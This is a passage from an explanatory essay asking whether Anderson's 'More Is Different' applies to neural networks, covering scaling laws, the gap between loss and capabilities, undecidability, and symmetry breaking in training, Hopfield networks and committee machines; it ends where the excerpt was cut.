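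Researchers can get such support by changing a task slightly and checking whether the model can still do it. Bender and Koller describe a test of argument comprehension on which BERT, a language model from 2018, did surprisingly well. When other researchers added versions of the questions with one statement negated, its score fell to chance, so it had probably been relying on particular words. Chatbots have made similar mistakes with an old riddle in which a father dies in a car crash and a surgeon says of the injured boy, "that boy is my son". The expected answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. Some models still gave that answer when the riddle had the mother die in the crash instead.

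Failures need interpreting too. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues point out that people asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark often answer "two", although the Ark was Noah's. They also discuss models that miscount the letter r in "strawberry". A model may receive the word as three tokens, "str", "aw" and "berry", rather than as separate letters. The mistake is then better evidence about the model's input than about whether it can count.

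## How much of a trained network's behaviour can be worked out from its rules?

The constructionist hypothesis, which people assume when they dismiss AI as "just" next-token prediction, is easier to test on a neural network than on a piece of metal. Nobody can list the positions of the 10²² atoms in a crystal, but a network's developers keep all its weights in a file, and the program that uses them is short. Anyone with the file and a large enough computer can run the model to find out how it continues a given text.

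The constructionist hypothesis, read literally, is therefore true of networks. But calculating one answer is the easiest thing people might want to work out. A developer may also want to predict how a finished model will behave on untried prompts, or to predict a new model's abilities before spending a fortune on training it.

### Running the model

To process one token, a network does roughly two operations for every weight, a multiplication and an addition. Karpathy's miniature model has 4,192 weights, so it needs about 8,400 operations per token. A person doing one operation per second by hand could produce one letter of a made-up name in a little over two hours. GPT-3 needs about 350 billion operations per token, which would take the same person 11,000 years.

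Working out a trained network's prediction from its rules is in one way easier than working out the physics of a small magnet. The standard calculation for a magnet of 100 spins adds up about 10³⁰ arrangements, while the network's prediction takes a single pass through its layers.

A chatbot draws each token at random, so getting exactly the same answer twice requires reusing the same random numbers or always taking the most probable token. Computers also round their sums, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digit. Occasionally this changes which of two almost equally probable tokens is chosen, and the answers diverge from there. Engineers can avoid both problems by controlling the random numbers and the order of the additions.

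Training is also a calculation, so someone with the same text, program and random starting weights could repeat it and get the same model. But repeating it would take as much computation as the original training, which doesn't help a developer who wants to know the result in advance.

A complete record of GPT-3 answering a question would be much like the mountain of tape Weinberg imagined for a glass of water. It would contain hundreds of billions of multiplications and additions for each token, and no entry would be labelled "arithmetic" or "sarcasm".

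### Prompts that nobody has tried

Suppose a developer wants to know whether any prompt will make a model reveal a password. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰ prompts just ten tokens long, which is far too many to try. The developer needs a way to draw a general conclusion from the weights.

No known method does this quickly for every network. Let r(z) again be the step that turns negative numbers into zero. If x and y are each 0 or 1, then

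1 − r(x + y − 1)

is 0 when both inputs are 1, and otherwise 1. This is NAND, the operation that Gu and colleagues built out of spins, so a network can reproduce any logic circuit. Asking whether any input makes the network output 1 then amounts to asking whether any setting of the switches turns on a circuit. With 100 switches there are about 10³⁰ settings. Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that checking even simple properties of networks with this bending step is NP-complete. A method that was fast in every case would therefore also solve a huge family of other problems for which nobody has found one.

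The obstacle here is the amount of computation needed, and it arises only in the worst case. Much of a trained network's behaviour is regular, and nobody designed the network to be hard to predict. For example, we can predict that a chatbot will answer most French questions in French without running 10⁵⁰ trials.

### What the training objective predicts

In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) made predictions of this kind without looking at any weights. (Autoregression is another name for predicting the next token.) They borrowed their method from biology. Clark's nutcracker, a bird that stores thousands of seeds a year, does better on tests of spatial memory than the scrub jay, a relative that relies much less on stored seeds. A biologist could guess this from the problem each bird has to solve, without examining its brain.

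Language models are trained to predict internet text. McCoy and colleagues therefore expected them to do better on common tasks than on equally difficult rare ones, and better when the correct answer is probable text, even in tasks where probability ought to be irrelevant. They expected the probability of the input to have a smaller effect.

Their main example is a shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. People on internet forums often use a shift of 13, known as rot-13, to hide spoilers. Decoding takes no guesswork because only one message fits the code. In terms of probability, the best message is the one with the highest value of

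P(code | message) × P(message)

The first factor is how well the message fits the code, and the second is how common such a message is. For a perfect decoder, the first factor is zero for every message but one, so the second can't change the result. A network that has learned the cipher imperfectly will leave some probability for near misses. Suppose the first factor is 0.9 for the correct message and 0.1 for a near miss, but the near miss is 20 times more common. Multiplying the factors gives the near miss a higher score, 2 against 0.9. McCoy and colleagues claim only that a network's mistakes should follow this pattern, not that the network carries out the calculation.

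They tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eleven tasks, most of which a short, fixed procedure can solve. To vary the probability of the text, they took 100 sentences from a news site, replaced some of the words with unlikely ones of the same length, and finally shuffled the words. GPT-4's results included these:

| Task | Accuracy in the probable case | Accuracy in the improbable case |
|---|---|---|
| Decode a simple cipher | 51% (likely sentence) | 13% (unlikely word sequence) |
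| Reverse the order of words | 97% (likely sentence) | 53% (unlikely word sequence) |
| Translate into Pig Latin | 42% (usual version) | 23% (rare version) |
| Encode a message in rot-13 | 21% (likely sentence) | 11% (unlikely word sequence) |

The wrong answers were often fluent sentences. In one message with a shift of 12, the hidden sentence was "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning". GPT-4 decoded it as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." Both models spelled almost all of 1,000 test words correctly, so not knowing how to spell can't explain such errors.

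Working upward from a simple description succeeded here, but only to a limited extent. McCoy and colleagues needed facts about the internet as well as the training objective, such as that rot-13 is about 60 times more common there than a shift of 2. They predicted comparisons, and their argument doesn't yield the figures of 51 and 13 percent. On rot-13 encoding, GPT-3.5 showed no significant effect of the input's probability. They also left the later phases of training out of their analysis, reasoning that next-word prediction takes up much more of the training.

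"Embers of Autoregression" argues that some tasks are harder than others for a language model, and explicitly rejects the reductive conclusion that a language model can't do them. Later tests support that caution. The 2024 version of the paper added models from Anthropic, Meta and Google and found the same pattern. In a separate study that year, Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy had GPT-4 write out its steps when decoding shift ciphers, and its accuracy still ranged from 26 to 70 percent depending on how probable the answer was.

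McCoy's group then tested o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, trained with reinforcement learning to work through problems at length before answering. It did much better than earlier models, especially on rare versions of common tasks, such as making an acronym from the second letter of each word instead of the first. But it was still more accurate on probable text, and it used more tokens to reach an answer in improbable cases. So reasoning from the next-token objective had correctly predicted where models would be weak, but further training could remove much of the weakness.

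### Predicting the loss

Developers can forecast one property of a model very well before they train it, namely its loss. In 2020 Jared Kaplan, a physicist, and colleagues at OpenAI and Johns Hopkins University found that the loss falls as a power law in the number of weights, the amount of text and the amount of computation. For the number of weights, N, the relation was

loss ≈ (constant / N)^0.076

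as long as neither text nor computation ran short. Ten times as many weights would cut the loss by about 16 percent, and another factor of ten would cut what remained by 16 percent again.

Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, put the weights and the text into one formula in 2022. With D for the number of training tokens, it is

loss = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

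The first term is the loss that would remain for an infinitely large model with infinite text, since nobody can predict human writing perfectly. The other two terms are the extra loss from having too few weights and too little text. DeepMind already had a model called Gopher, with 280 billion weights and 300 billion training tokens. The formula gives it a loss of 1.69 + 0.05 + 0.25 = 1.99. A model with 70 billion weights and 1.4 trillion tokens would take a similar amount of computation, but its loss should be 1.69 + 0.08 + 0.16, or about 1.94. DeepMind trained that model, Chinchilla, and it did beat Gopher with a quarter of the weights.

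Researchers at Epoch AI later refitted the data and got noticeably different constants, so the exact numbers are less reliable than the shape of the curve. That shape has held over a very wide range. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computation.

Someone who has studied small networks can extrapolate the loss of large ones, whereas extrapolating from small systems to large ones fails for a magnet below its transition temperature. But Hoffmann and colleagues got the constants in their scaling law by training more than 400 smaller models and measuring them, not by deriving them from gradient descent. Huang and Deng (2026), in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, report that the mechanism behind scaling laws is still under investigation.

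Theorists can derive the course of training for an idealised network with infinitely wide layers. With suitably scaled starting weights, each weight in a very wide network has to move only slightly to change the output. The output then changes almost in proportion to those small movements, which makes the equations solvable. Researchers call this the "lazy" regime because the features that the network detects hardly change during training. It therefore leaves out the kind of learning that produced the mood tracking in Radford's network. Other theories describe how features change, but Huang and Deng list the gap between infinite and finite width among the open challenges. Theorists have done the first of Anderson's two impossible things, solving the infinite problem, for some kinds of network. Their main difficulty is the second, applying the answer to finite networks.

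A scaling law also applies only to a fixed training method. A better design or better text changes the constants, and the formula doesn't predict when such improvements will come. Cotra and Denain found a sevenfold acceleration, starting in February 2026, in OpenAI's record of its own losses, which Pachocki published in November 2026. Under a fixed method, each further increase in computation brings a smaller improvement than the last, so a curve that suddenly steepens suggests a new method or a very large increase in computation.

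gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers an explanation that needs both. OpenAI had reportedly failed to scale up pre-training for two years, and then applied two years of accumulated research to a model code-named Spud in about March 2026, with larger training runs soon after. This fits the date of the bend, though gw presents it as the explanation to beat and not as established fact. If it is right, the bend came from the company's history, which nobody could have read off a scaling law.

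Part of the curve's shape may also come from the measurement. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) reports this worry from the philosopher Toby Ord but expresses doubt about it. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so such a change can raise the loss per token without making the model worse. That could distort comparisons across the 2024 change, but it wouldn't by itself produce a bend in 2026.

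### From loss to abilities

Knowing a model's loss would be much more useful if people could work out from it what the model could do. Pachocki argues that progress in prediction is the key to understanding progress in AI, and Raschka is fascinated by how well the loss still tracks models' real-world performance. Two weeks after Pachocki's post, Kaplan (2026), now chief science officer at Anthropic, replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He agrees that the loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pre-training, but objects that it doesn't depend on the reinforcement learning that comes afterwards.

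His figures appear in 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report on the exchange. The table lists OpenAI's losses beside scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale. Anthropic calculates its own version of the index, and the last column gives the scores from Epoch AI, the research group that created the index.

| Model | Loss on OpenAI's code | Anthropic's score | Epoch AI's score |
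|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | 129 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 142.7 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 147.1 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 137.6 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss when predicting code, but o3 scores about 20 points higher in ability. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 predicts better than o3 but scores about ten points lower, so ranking them by loss puts them in the wrong order. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also have practically the same loss, but score 130, 132.9 and 140.5.

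Pachocki had anticipated the objection, and his post lists advances outside pre-training among the weaknesses of the measure, as Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) point out in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. The disagreement is about how much progress the measure misses. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimates this for reasoning models whose weights anyone can download. Among models with the same base-model loss, ability rose about 52 percent as fast as it did for the best such models overall (uncertainty range 35 to 75 percent). By that estimate, someone who tracked only the loss would miss around half of recent progress. Ivanov isn't sure that the figure applies to the leading companies' closed models.

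Even without reinforcement learning, we couldn't tell from the loss which abilities a model has, because the loss is an average over all tokens. Suppose that ten tokens in a 1,000-token text are the answers to sums. If a model learns arithmetic and its probability for each of those answers rises from 0.1 to 0.9, the loss falls by 10/1,000 × ln 9, or about 0.022. The loss would fall by the same amount if the model learned no arithmetic but raised its probability for each of the other 990 tokens by about 2 percent.

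A model can also be very capable and still have a very high loss. Larsen and colleagues note that someone could surely build an extremely capable model that never uses the letter "Z". If that model gave every token containing a "z" a probability of zero, its loss on ordinary English would be infinite, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, said in response to OpenAI's graph that "not one soul upon the Earth" had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. This is fair for the graph as a whole, but companies have forecast particular abilities. OpenAI predicted how often GPT-4 would solve a set of programming problems by extrapolating from models trained with at most a thousandth of the computation. It had to choose the ability first and measure it in the smaller models, so the method doesn't work for an ability that nobody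 has thought to test or that small models lack entirely. OpenAI said in the same report that some abilities remained hard to predict.

The steep fall in OpenAI's loss in 2026 is similarly ambiguous. In 机器之心's account, METR, the evaluation group that Cotra and Denain work with, found that scores on the capabilities index didn't accelerate as much. So the same drop in loss can come with different gains in ability at different times, even at a single company. Pachocki's side can answer that the loss may give early warning of abilities that existing tests miss, which is an advantage over a list of tests. But it wouldn't show which abilities had improved.

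More computing power would not close this gap. OpenAI has already run every model on its graph and can measure each one's loss to three decimal places. It lacks concepts that connect the loss, or the weights, to skills such as writing a proof or finding a bug. This kind of failure of construction matches Anderson's examples from physics better than the other kinds do. It may also be temporary, as it was for superconductivity.

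### Programs that never stop

Some questions about infinite grids of spins have no general method of solution. The same could be true of a neural network only if its calculation were unlimited in some way. A fixed network that writes at most 1,000 tokens always finishes, so a computer can answer any question about what it writes in response to a given prompt.

Suppose a network can generate text of any length and stops only if it produces an end marker. Whether it will ever stop is decidable in principle. A real model uses only a limited stretch of recent text, its context window, and if it always picks the most probable token, the contents of the window determine the next one. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a window of a million, there are about 10^5,000,000 possible contents. Within roughly that many steps, the model must either stop or return to earlier contents, after which it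 will repeat the same loop forever. Running the model for that many steps would therefore settle the question, but it would take far longer than the age of the universe.

The result changes if the model has unlimited memory. Jorge Pérez, Javier Marinković and Pablo Barceló proved in 2019 that an idealised transformer, with no limit on its steps or on the precision of its numbers, can carry out any computation that a computer can. In 2024, Dale Schuurmans, Hanjun Dai and Francesco Zanini wrote a prompt that made a commercial model, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, correctly apply each of 2,027 simple rules for rewriting text. Those rules are enough to imitate a universal computer if the text can grow without limit.

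Turing's theorem then implies that no algorithm can determine, for every starting text, whether such a system will eventually stop. Particular cases can still be easy, since a program that only prints "hello" will stop even when it runs on a chatbot.

This undecidability comes from the ability to run arbitrary programs, not from training, the number of weights or what a network has learned about language. The behaviour of a 1980s home computer with unlimited memory would be undecidable too, even though engineers understand every part of the machine. Undecidability therefore can't explain why neural networks are harder to understand than ordinary software.

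## Do neural networks break symmetries as they learn?

Broken symmetry was Anderson's main reason for thinking that nobody can extrapolate from small systems to large ones. If neural networks also break symmetries as they learn, his argument applies to them directly, not just by analogy. Networks certainly have symmetries, but whether training breaks them the way cooling breaks a magnet's symmetry is less clear.

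### Symmetries of the weights

A network computes an output f(θ, x) from its weights, θ, and an input, x. A parameter symmetry is a change g to the weights that leaves the output the same for every input:

f(θ, x) = f(gθ, x)

Ziyin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Parameter Symmetry Breaking and Restoration Determines the Hierarchical Learning in AI Systems*, list the kinds that are common in neural networks. They include these four:

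| Symmetry | Change to the weights | Why the output stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation | Swap two neurons in a hidden layer, along with their incoming and outgoing connections | The next layer adds up the same numbers in a different order |
| Rescaling | Double a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and halve its outgoing ones | Doubling the neuron's input doubles its output, and the halving cancels this |
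| Sign flip | Reverse the signs of all of a tanh neuron's incoming and outgoing weights | tanh(−z) = −tanh(z), so the two reversals cancel |
| Double rotation | Multiply a transformer's query matrix by a matrix M and its key matrix by the inverse of M | Attention depends only on the product of the two matrices, where M and its inverse cancel |

(ReLU, short for rectified linear unit, is the rule that changes negative numbers to zero. Hidden layers are those between the input and the output.)

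The last symmetry comes from the way attention compares tokens. The network multiplies the current token's numbers by the query matrix and an earlier token's numbers by the key matrix, then scores how well the results match. If each matrix were a single number, a query weight of 2 and a key weight of 3 would give the same scores as 4 and 1.5, because both pairs multiply to 6. With full matrices, multiplying the query matrix by any matrix that has an inverse leaves the scores unchanged, as long as the key matrix changes to compensate.

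These symmetries follow from a network's design, so they hold whatever data it trains on. A layer of 64 neurons can be ordered in about 10⁸⁹ ways, and the network computes the same function with every ordering.

### Two neurons and two jobs

The smallest network with a permutation symmetry has two neurons. Suppose that

f(x) = relu(w₁x) + relu(w₂x)

has to learn the absolute value |x| from two examples, x = 1 and x = −1. The right output is 1 in both cases. A neuron with a positive weight responds only to positive inputs, and one with a negative weight only to negative inputs. Swapping w₁ and w₂ makes no difference to the output.

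Start both weights at 0.1. While both are positive, the output is w₁ + w₂ at x = 1 and zero at x = −1, so the mean squared error is

½[(w₁ + w₂ − 1)² + 1]

The gradient is w₁ + w₂ − 1 for both weights, which is −0.8 at the start. With a step size of 0.1, gradient descent moves both to 0.18, then to 0.244, and eventually to 0.5. They stay equal because they always receive the same gradient. The network is then right at x = 1 but still outputs 0 at x = −1, which leaves an error of 1/2. Further training can't help, because neither neuron responds to negative inputs.

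If the weights instead start at 0.1 and −0.1, the gradients are −0.9 and 0.9, so the first step takes the weights to 0.19 and −0.19. They end at 1 and −1, where the error is 0. If the starting values are swapped, the weights end at −1 and 1.

This network can compute |x| only if its two neurons differ, although the rules treat them identically. In this sense the ability depends on a broken symmetry. But the network computes the same function whichever neuron handles the positive inputs.

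The successful run depended on starting weights that had opposite signs, not just different values. Weights that start at 0.1 and 0.3 reach 0.4 and 0.6, and the error is again 1/2. The difference of 0.2 stays the same, whereas in a cold magnet even a tiny departure from zero magnetization grows by itself. Developers start real networks from random weights partly so that the neurons differ from the beginning. Bürgin, Herbst and colleagues (2026) explain in *Beyond Structural Symmetries* that in an ordinary layer these starting weights determine which neuron takes on which feature.

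### Do drops in the loss come from broken symmetry?

Ziyin and colleagues think symmetry explains much more than this. Their main hypothesis is that the breaking and restoring of parameter symmetries is the primary cause of three patterns in AI systems: learning in abrupt stages, matching a model's complexity to its task's, and forming more abstract features in later layers. They cite Anderson when they suggest that symmetry could supply universal laws of learning.

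They measure symmetry breaking by how far the weights are from the average of all their symmetric versions. For two neurons, this means replacing both weights with their mean and adding up the squared changes. The result is 0 for weights of 0.5 and 0.5, 0.02 for 0.4 and 0.6, and 2 for 1 and −1. They count a symmetry as broken when the measure passes a threshold, usually set between 0.05 and 0.2.

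Ziyin and colleagues trained a student network to imitate another network with fixed random weights. Both had five layers, with 64 tanh neurons in each hidden layer. The student's weights started close to zero, so its neurons were nearly identical. The researchers sorted its first-layer neurons by the size of their weights and tracked the distance between each neighbouring pair over 50,000 training steps. The loss stayed level for long periods and then fell steeply, and the steep falls coincided with the distance between pairs of neurons crossing a threshold. The results were similar with two other kinds of neuron.

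The timing is weak evidence that breaking the symmetry caused the loss to fall. When the loss falls quickly, the weights are usually changing quickly, so distances between neurons would tend to cross a threshold then whether or not the broken symmetry was responsible. The result also depends on starting with weights near zero. With ordinary random starting weights, most pairs of neurons would already be far apart, and this measure would count the symmetry as broken before training began.

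Better evidence comes from experiments that remove a symmetry. Networks that classify photographs often end training with nearly identical last-layer activity for all photographs of the same class, an effect called neural collapse. Ziyin and colleagues trained one such network normally and another with fixed random changes to its design that removed the permutation symmetry. Only the normal network showed the collapse, but the other could still be trained. They also note that removing symmetries helps networks avoid saddle points, where the gradient is zero although the loss could still fall in some direction. In those networks, the symmetry hinders learning more than it contributes to ability.

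They present their proposal as a set of hypotheses for others to confirm or refute. They concede that symmetry may have to act together with other effects, that some of the patterns can occur without it, and that something more fundamental may underlie it. Ersoy, Ladewig and Wiesner (2026) describe the proposal as a position paper in *Informative Fisher Modes in Neural Networks as a Result of Explicit Symmetry Breaking*.

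### A transition with two weights

One of these other effects is weight decay, a penalty for large weights that developers often add to the loss. It pulls neurons back towards the symmetric state, while the data may push them away from it. Take a network that multiplies its input by u and then by w, and that should learn to multiply by 1. With a penalty of strength γ, the quantity to minimise is

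(uw − 1)² + γ(u² + w²)

Reversing the signs of both weights changes nothing, and u = w = 0 is the symmetric state. If γ is 1 or more, that state is the best one and the network learns nothing. Below 1, there are two equally good states:

u = w = √(1 − γ) and u = w = −√(1 − γ)

At γ = 0.19, for instance, the weights are both 0.9 or both −0.9, and the network multiplies its input by 0.81. The weights grow from zero as the square root of the distance from the transition, just as magnetization does in the mean-field equation. With three weights in a row, the best product instead jumps from 0 to 0.5 when γ falls below about 0.40. Ersoy and colleagues credit Ziyin and Masahito Ueda with deriving in 2023 that, for networks in general, the transition is continuous with one hidden layer and abrupt with more.

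The mathematics is close to that of a magnet, but this network has only two weights. Its transition is perfectly sharp because it has no thermal motion, which smooths the transition in a finite magnet. A sharp transition in training therefore does not by itself show that many parts are acting together.

### Committee machines

Large numbers do matter in committee machines, two-layer networks in which every hidden neuron has an equal and fixed influence on the output, like a committee member with one vote. Training changes only the first layer. Researchers usually train one committee machine, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher, whose weights are fixed. They can then check for specialization, in which each student neuron comes to match one particular teacher neuron.

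In 1995 David Saad and Sara Solla found that a student's error falls at first and then stays on a long plateau, where every student neuron matches every teacher neuron equally well. Zhou, Barbier and Goldt (2026), in *Mesoscopic learning dynamics of extensive-width neural networks*, recount that the student escapes because this symmetric state is unstable. Small differences among the student's neurons grow exponentially until each neuron specializes and the error falls again. This resembles a magnet much more than the two-neuron example does. If the starting differences are a thousand times smaller, the plateau lasts longer by only about the time they take to double ten times.

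Afanah and Rosenow (2026), in *Continuous Specialization Transition in the Soft Committee Machine with ReLU Activation*, calculated how much data a student network needs for its neurons to specialize. They gave the student and its teacher the same number of ReLU neurons, and let both that number and the number of inputs go to infinity, with far more inputs than neurons. They calculated which weights are typical rather than following a training run. They assumed that the probability of any setting of the weights falls exponentially with its total error on the training examples, as the probability of an arrangement of spins falls with its energy. The inverse temperature β sets how steeply the probability falls.

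Their order parameter is

Δ = R − S

where R measures how well a student neuron matches its own teacher neuron and S how well it matches each of the others. With little data, Δ is zero and the error stays at 1/4 − 1/(2π), or about 0.09. Specialization begins when the number of examples per weight passes

α = 2π/β + (π − 2)/2

At zero temperature, where β is infinite, the threshold is about 0.57 examples per weight. A student with 1,000 inputs and 10 hidden neurons has 10,000 weights, so it would reach the threshold at roughly 5,700 examples. Just beyond the threshold, Δ grows as the square root of the extra data. With much more data, Δ approaches 1 and the error falls towards zero.

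Here the student goes through the transition as data is added, not neurons. With S-shaped neurons instead of ReLU, specialization appears abruptly, and a student can get stuck in the unspecialized state even when it has enough data to do better. Both kinds of student break the same permutation symmetry, so we can't predict from the symmetry alone whether the improvement will be gradual or abrupt.

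Thériault (2025), in *Explaining Machine Learning and Memorization with Statistical Mechanics*, found that another type of network, the restricted Boltzmann machine, learns in stages. When the teacher's neurons resemble one another, the student learns them in increasing detail as the number of examples grows.

Zhou and colleagues studied how training unfolds over time, which Afanah and Rosenow's calculation doesn't describe. Their networks are wider, with the number of hidden neurons growing in proportion to the number of inputs. The student starts from random weights and trains on a new example at every step. It first learns a simplified version of the teacher's function, made of linear and quadratic terms, without any student neuron matching a particular teacher neuron. The loss falls in two stages during this period and in a third when neurons specialize. For ReLU neurons, the time until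 specialization grows almost as the fourth power of the width, so doubling the width makes it somewhat less than 16 times as long.

These results complicate the hypothesis that broken symmetry drives each drop in the loss, because the first two drops come before the neurons specialize. They also differ from the physics of a magnet, where a single new number describes the broken state well. Zhou and colleagues could describe the early learning with a few collective variables, but they found no such short description once the neurons had specialized.

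### Spin glasses and Hopfield's network

Physicists were applying the theory of magnets to neural networks long before anyone trained a large language model. Quanta Magazine's *The Strange Physics That Gave Birth to AI* (2025) traces the connection to spin glasses, alloys such as gold with a little iron in it. Below a certain temperature, their spins freeze in a disordered arrangement instead of all lining up. Anderson and Sam Edwards published an influential model of spin glasses in 1975. The same year, David Sherrington and Scott Kirkpatrick proposed a model in which every spin interacts with every other at a randomly chosen strength. Some pairs favour pointing the same way and others opposite ways, so no arrangement satisfies every pair, and the system has many different stable states.

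The physicist John Hopfield realised that such states could serve as memories. *Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities* (Hopfield, 1982) describes a network in which each neuron is either firing or resting and is connected to every other neuron. To store a pattern, the network strengthens the connection between two neurons by 1 if they are in the same state and weakens it by 1 if they are in different states. Each neuron then repeatedly adds up its inputs and fires if the total is positive.

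Take four neurons, write +1 for firing and −1 for resting, and store the pattern (+1, +1, −1, −1). The first neuron now has a connection of +1 to the second and −1 to each of the other two. Suppose the network starts from a damaged copy, (−1, +1, −1, −1). The first neuron's total input is

(1 × 1) + (−1 × −1) + (−1 × −1) = 3

This is positive, so the neuron fires and the memory is complete. Each such update lowers the network's energy or leaves it unchanged. This energy has the same form as a magnet's, and Hopfield called the network "isomorphic with an Ising model".

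In simulations with 30 neurons and five memories, about 85 percent of random starts ended in a stored memory, 10 percent ended in a stable state with no obvious meaning, and the rest ended very close to a memory. A network of N neurons could hold about 0.15N memories before errors became severe. A memory is a property of the whole network, because no single connection contains it. Replacing every connection strength with its sign, +1 or −1, reduced the capacity only moderately.

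Hopfield's network is a good example of collective behaviour but a weaker one of broken symmetry. Reversing the state of every neuron leaves the energy the same, so the reverse of each memory is also stable, just as a magnet is stable pointing up or down. Hopfield called this symmetry inessential. No symmetry relates two different memories, such as pictures of a cat and a spaceship. The storage rule makes each of them stable.

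Hopfield shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics with Geoffrey Hinton, and *John Wettlaufer and Hans Hansson on the 2024 Nobel Prize* (2024), a commentary on the award, begins with "More Is Different". According to Quanta Magazine, researchers showed in 2020 that attention, a key part of the transformer, belongs to an extended family of Hopfield networks. This mathematical link concerns how neurons retrieve information when the weights are fixed, so it is little evidence of whether training breaks symmetries among the weights.

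In *Saddle Hierarchy in Dense Associative Memory*, Thériault and Tantari (2025) studied the weights of a trainable descendant of Hopfield's network. They found that the solution a small network learns is also a saddle point of a larger one. They used this to grow networks during training, splitting neurons into copies and then breaking the symmetry between them so they could become different. This greatly reduced the computation needed for training.

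### How far the comparison with a magnet holds

Symmetry breaking in a magnet starts with symmetric laws and many interacting parts, and neural networks have both. Swapping two neurons changes neither the output nor how gradient descent updates them. Neurons also affect one another during training because they contribute to the same output. In the two-neuron example, each weight's gradient, w₁ + w₂ − 1, depends on the other weight.

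The next requirement is at least two distinct states, and this is a problem for the comparison. A compass can show whether a magnet points up or down, but nobody can tell from a network's behaviour whether its first or second neuron handles the positive inputs, because the network computes the same function either way. Swapping two iron atoms in a crystal makes no difference either, and physicists don't count a particular atom's being in a particular place as a broken symmetry.

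This redundancy matters when we average networks. Suppose one training run ends with weights of 1 and −1 and another with −1 and 1. Averaging the two networks gives weights of 0 and 0, so the result always outputs 0 and has an error of 1. If we first swap the second network's neurons, the average is 1 and −1, with no error. Huang and Deng report that after this kind of realignment, much larger networks trained separately can often be averaged with almost no increase in loss. Many solutions that look different may therefore be the same solution with its neurons in a different order.

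A specialized student still computes a different function from an unspecialized one and makes fewer mistakes, but which specialized state it reaches doesn't matter.

Some symmetries do relate distinct states, but they come from the task. The absolute value is the same for x and −x, so reversing the signs of both weights in the two-neuron network leaves its error unchanged. The failed network, with weights of 0.5 and 0.5, outputs x for positive inputs and 0 for negative ones. Its mirror image, with weights of −0.5 and −0.5, outputs 0 for positive inputs and −x for negative ones. An input of 1 distinguishes the two networks, as a compass distinguishes a magnet's two possible directions. But both networks fail to learn the absolute value, and the one that succeeds keeps the mirror symmetry because it gives the same output for x and −x.

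In a magnet, the barrier between the two states grows with the number of spins. In networks, extra neurons can remove it. To get from weights of (1, −1) to (−1, 1), the first weight has to pass through zero. At that moment only one neuron is active, so the network is wrong about one of the two inputs and the error is at least 1/2. Now add a third neuron with a weight of 0. The trained network can change places without any error along the way:

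1. Lower the first weight from 1 to 0 while raising the third from 0 to 1.
2. Lower the first weight from 0 to −1 while raising the second from −1 to 0.
3. Raise the second weight from 0 to 1 while lowering the third from 1 to 0.

This is like swapping the contents of two glasses using an empty third. The weights are now (−1, 1, 0), and the outputs at 1 and −1 stayed correct throughout. Huang and Deng describe a general result that Quynh Nguyen proved in 2019. In sufficiently wide networks whose neurons follow a rule made of straight-line pieces, any two solutions are connected by a path on which the loss never rises above that of the worse solution. Greater size can therefore remove the barrier between solutions in a network, though it raises the barrier in a magnet.

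A trained network doesn't need such a barrier to stay as it is. Its weights are numbers in a file, and they stop changing when the developer stops training it.

Training is partly random because the program usually estimates each gradient from a small batch of examples. This randomness differs from one weight to another and changes as the network learns. Thermal motion, to which people often compare it, follows the same statistical rule everywhere in a magnet at a uniform temperature. Huang and Deng point out that training therefore need not settle into anything like thermal equilibrium. Calculations that assume equilibrium, such as Afanah and Rosenow's, may describe states that actual training never reaches.

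The loss also differs from the energy of a magnet because it depends on the training data, whereas the forces between iron atoms don't change when someone magnetizes the iron. Ersoy and colleagues use this difference to separate two kinds of symmetry breaking. In spontaneous breaking, the rules keep their symmetry and the system settles into a less symmetrical state. In explicit breaking, the rules lose the symmetry, as they do when someone places a magnet in an external field.

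Suppose the two-neuron network had to be right only at x = 1. With the first weight at 1, the second could be any negative number. Adding the example x = −1 changes the task and removes that freedom by fixing the second weight at −1. Ersoy and colleagues show that in linear networks, which have no bending step, learning a new feature removes a freedom in this explicit way. To that extent, learning is more like an outside field lining up a magnet's spins than like the spins lining up without one.

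The data can also create symmetries that the design lacks. A neuron with no connection to a particular pixel of an image isn't interchangeable with a neuron that is connected to it. But neighbouring pixels are usually similar, and Bürgin and colleagues show that the first neuron may be able to recover the missing information from them. The two neurons can then be interchangeable on the images the network receives.

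Committee machines have an order parameter, Δ, as magnets do, but calculating it requires a teacher whose neurons researchers can compare with the student's. Nobody has such a teacher for human writing. Huang and Deng accept that specialization is "reminiscent of symmetry breaking", but add that it leaves the network's exact permutation symmetry in place, and that both the order parameter and the existence of a sharp transition are "model dependent". Researchers therefore can't simply apply a result about committee machines to a chatbot. They would first have to find a variable that plays the role of Δ in a transformer and show that it changes when an ability appears.

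## Does greater size make a network different in kind?

A cold magnet becomes a different kind of object as it grows. With 100 spins its magnetization keeps reversing, but with 10²² spins it has a permanent north pole. Theorists test whether size changes networks in a similar way by letting the number of neurons in a layer, N, go to infinity. The result depends on how much they choose to make each neuron count towards the output, a choice that physicists studying iron never have to make.

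Take a network with one input, x, and one hidden layer:

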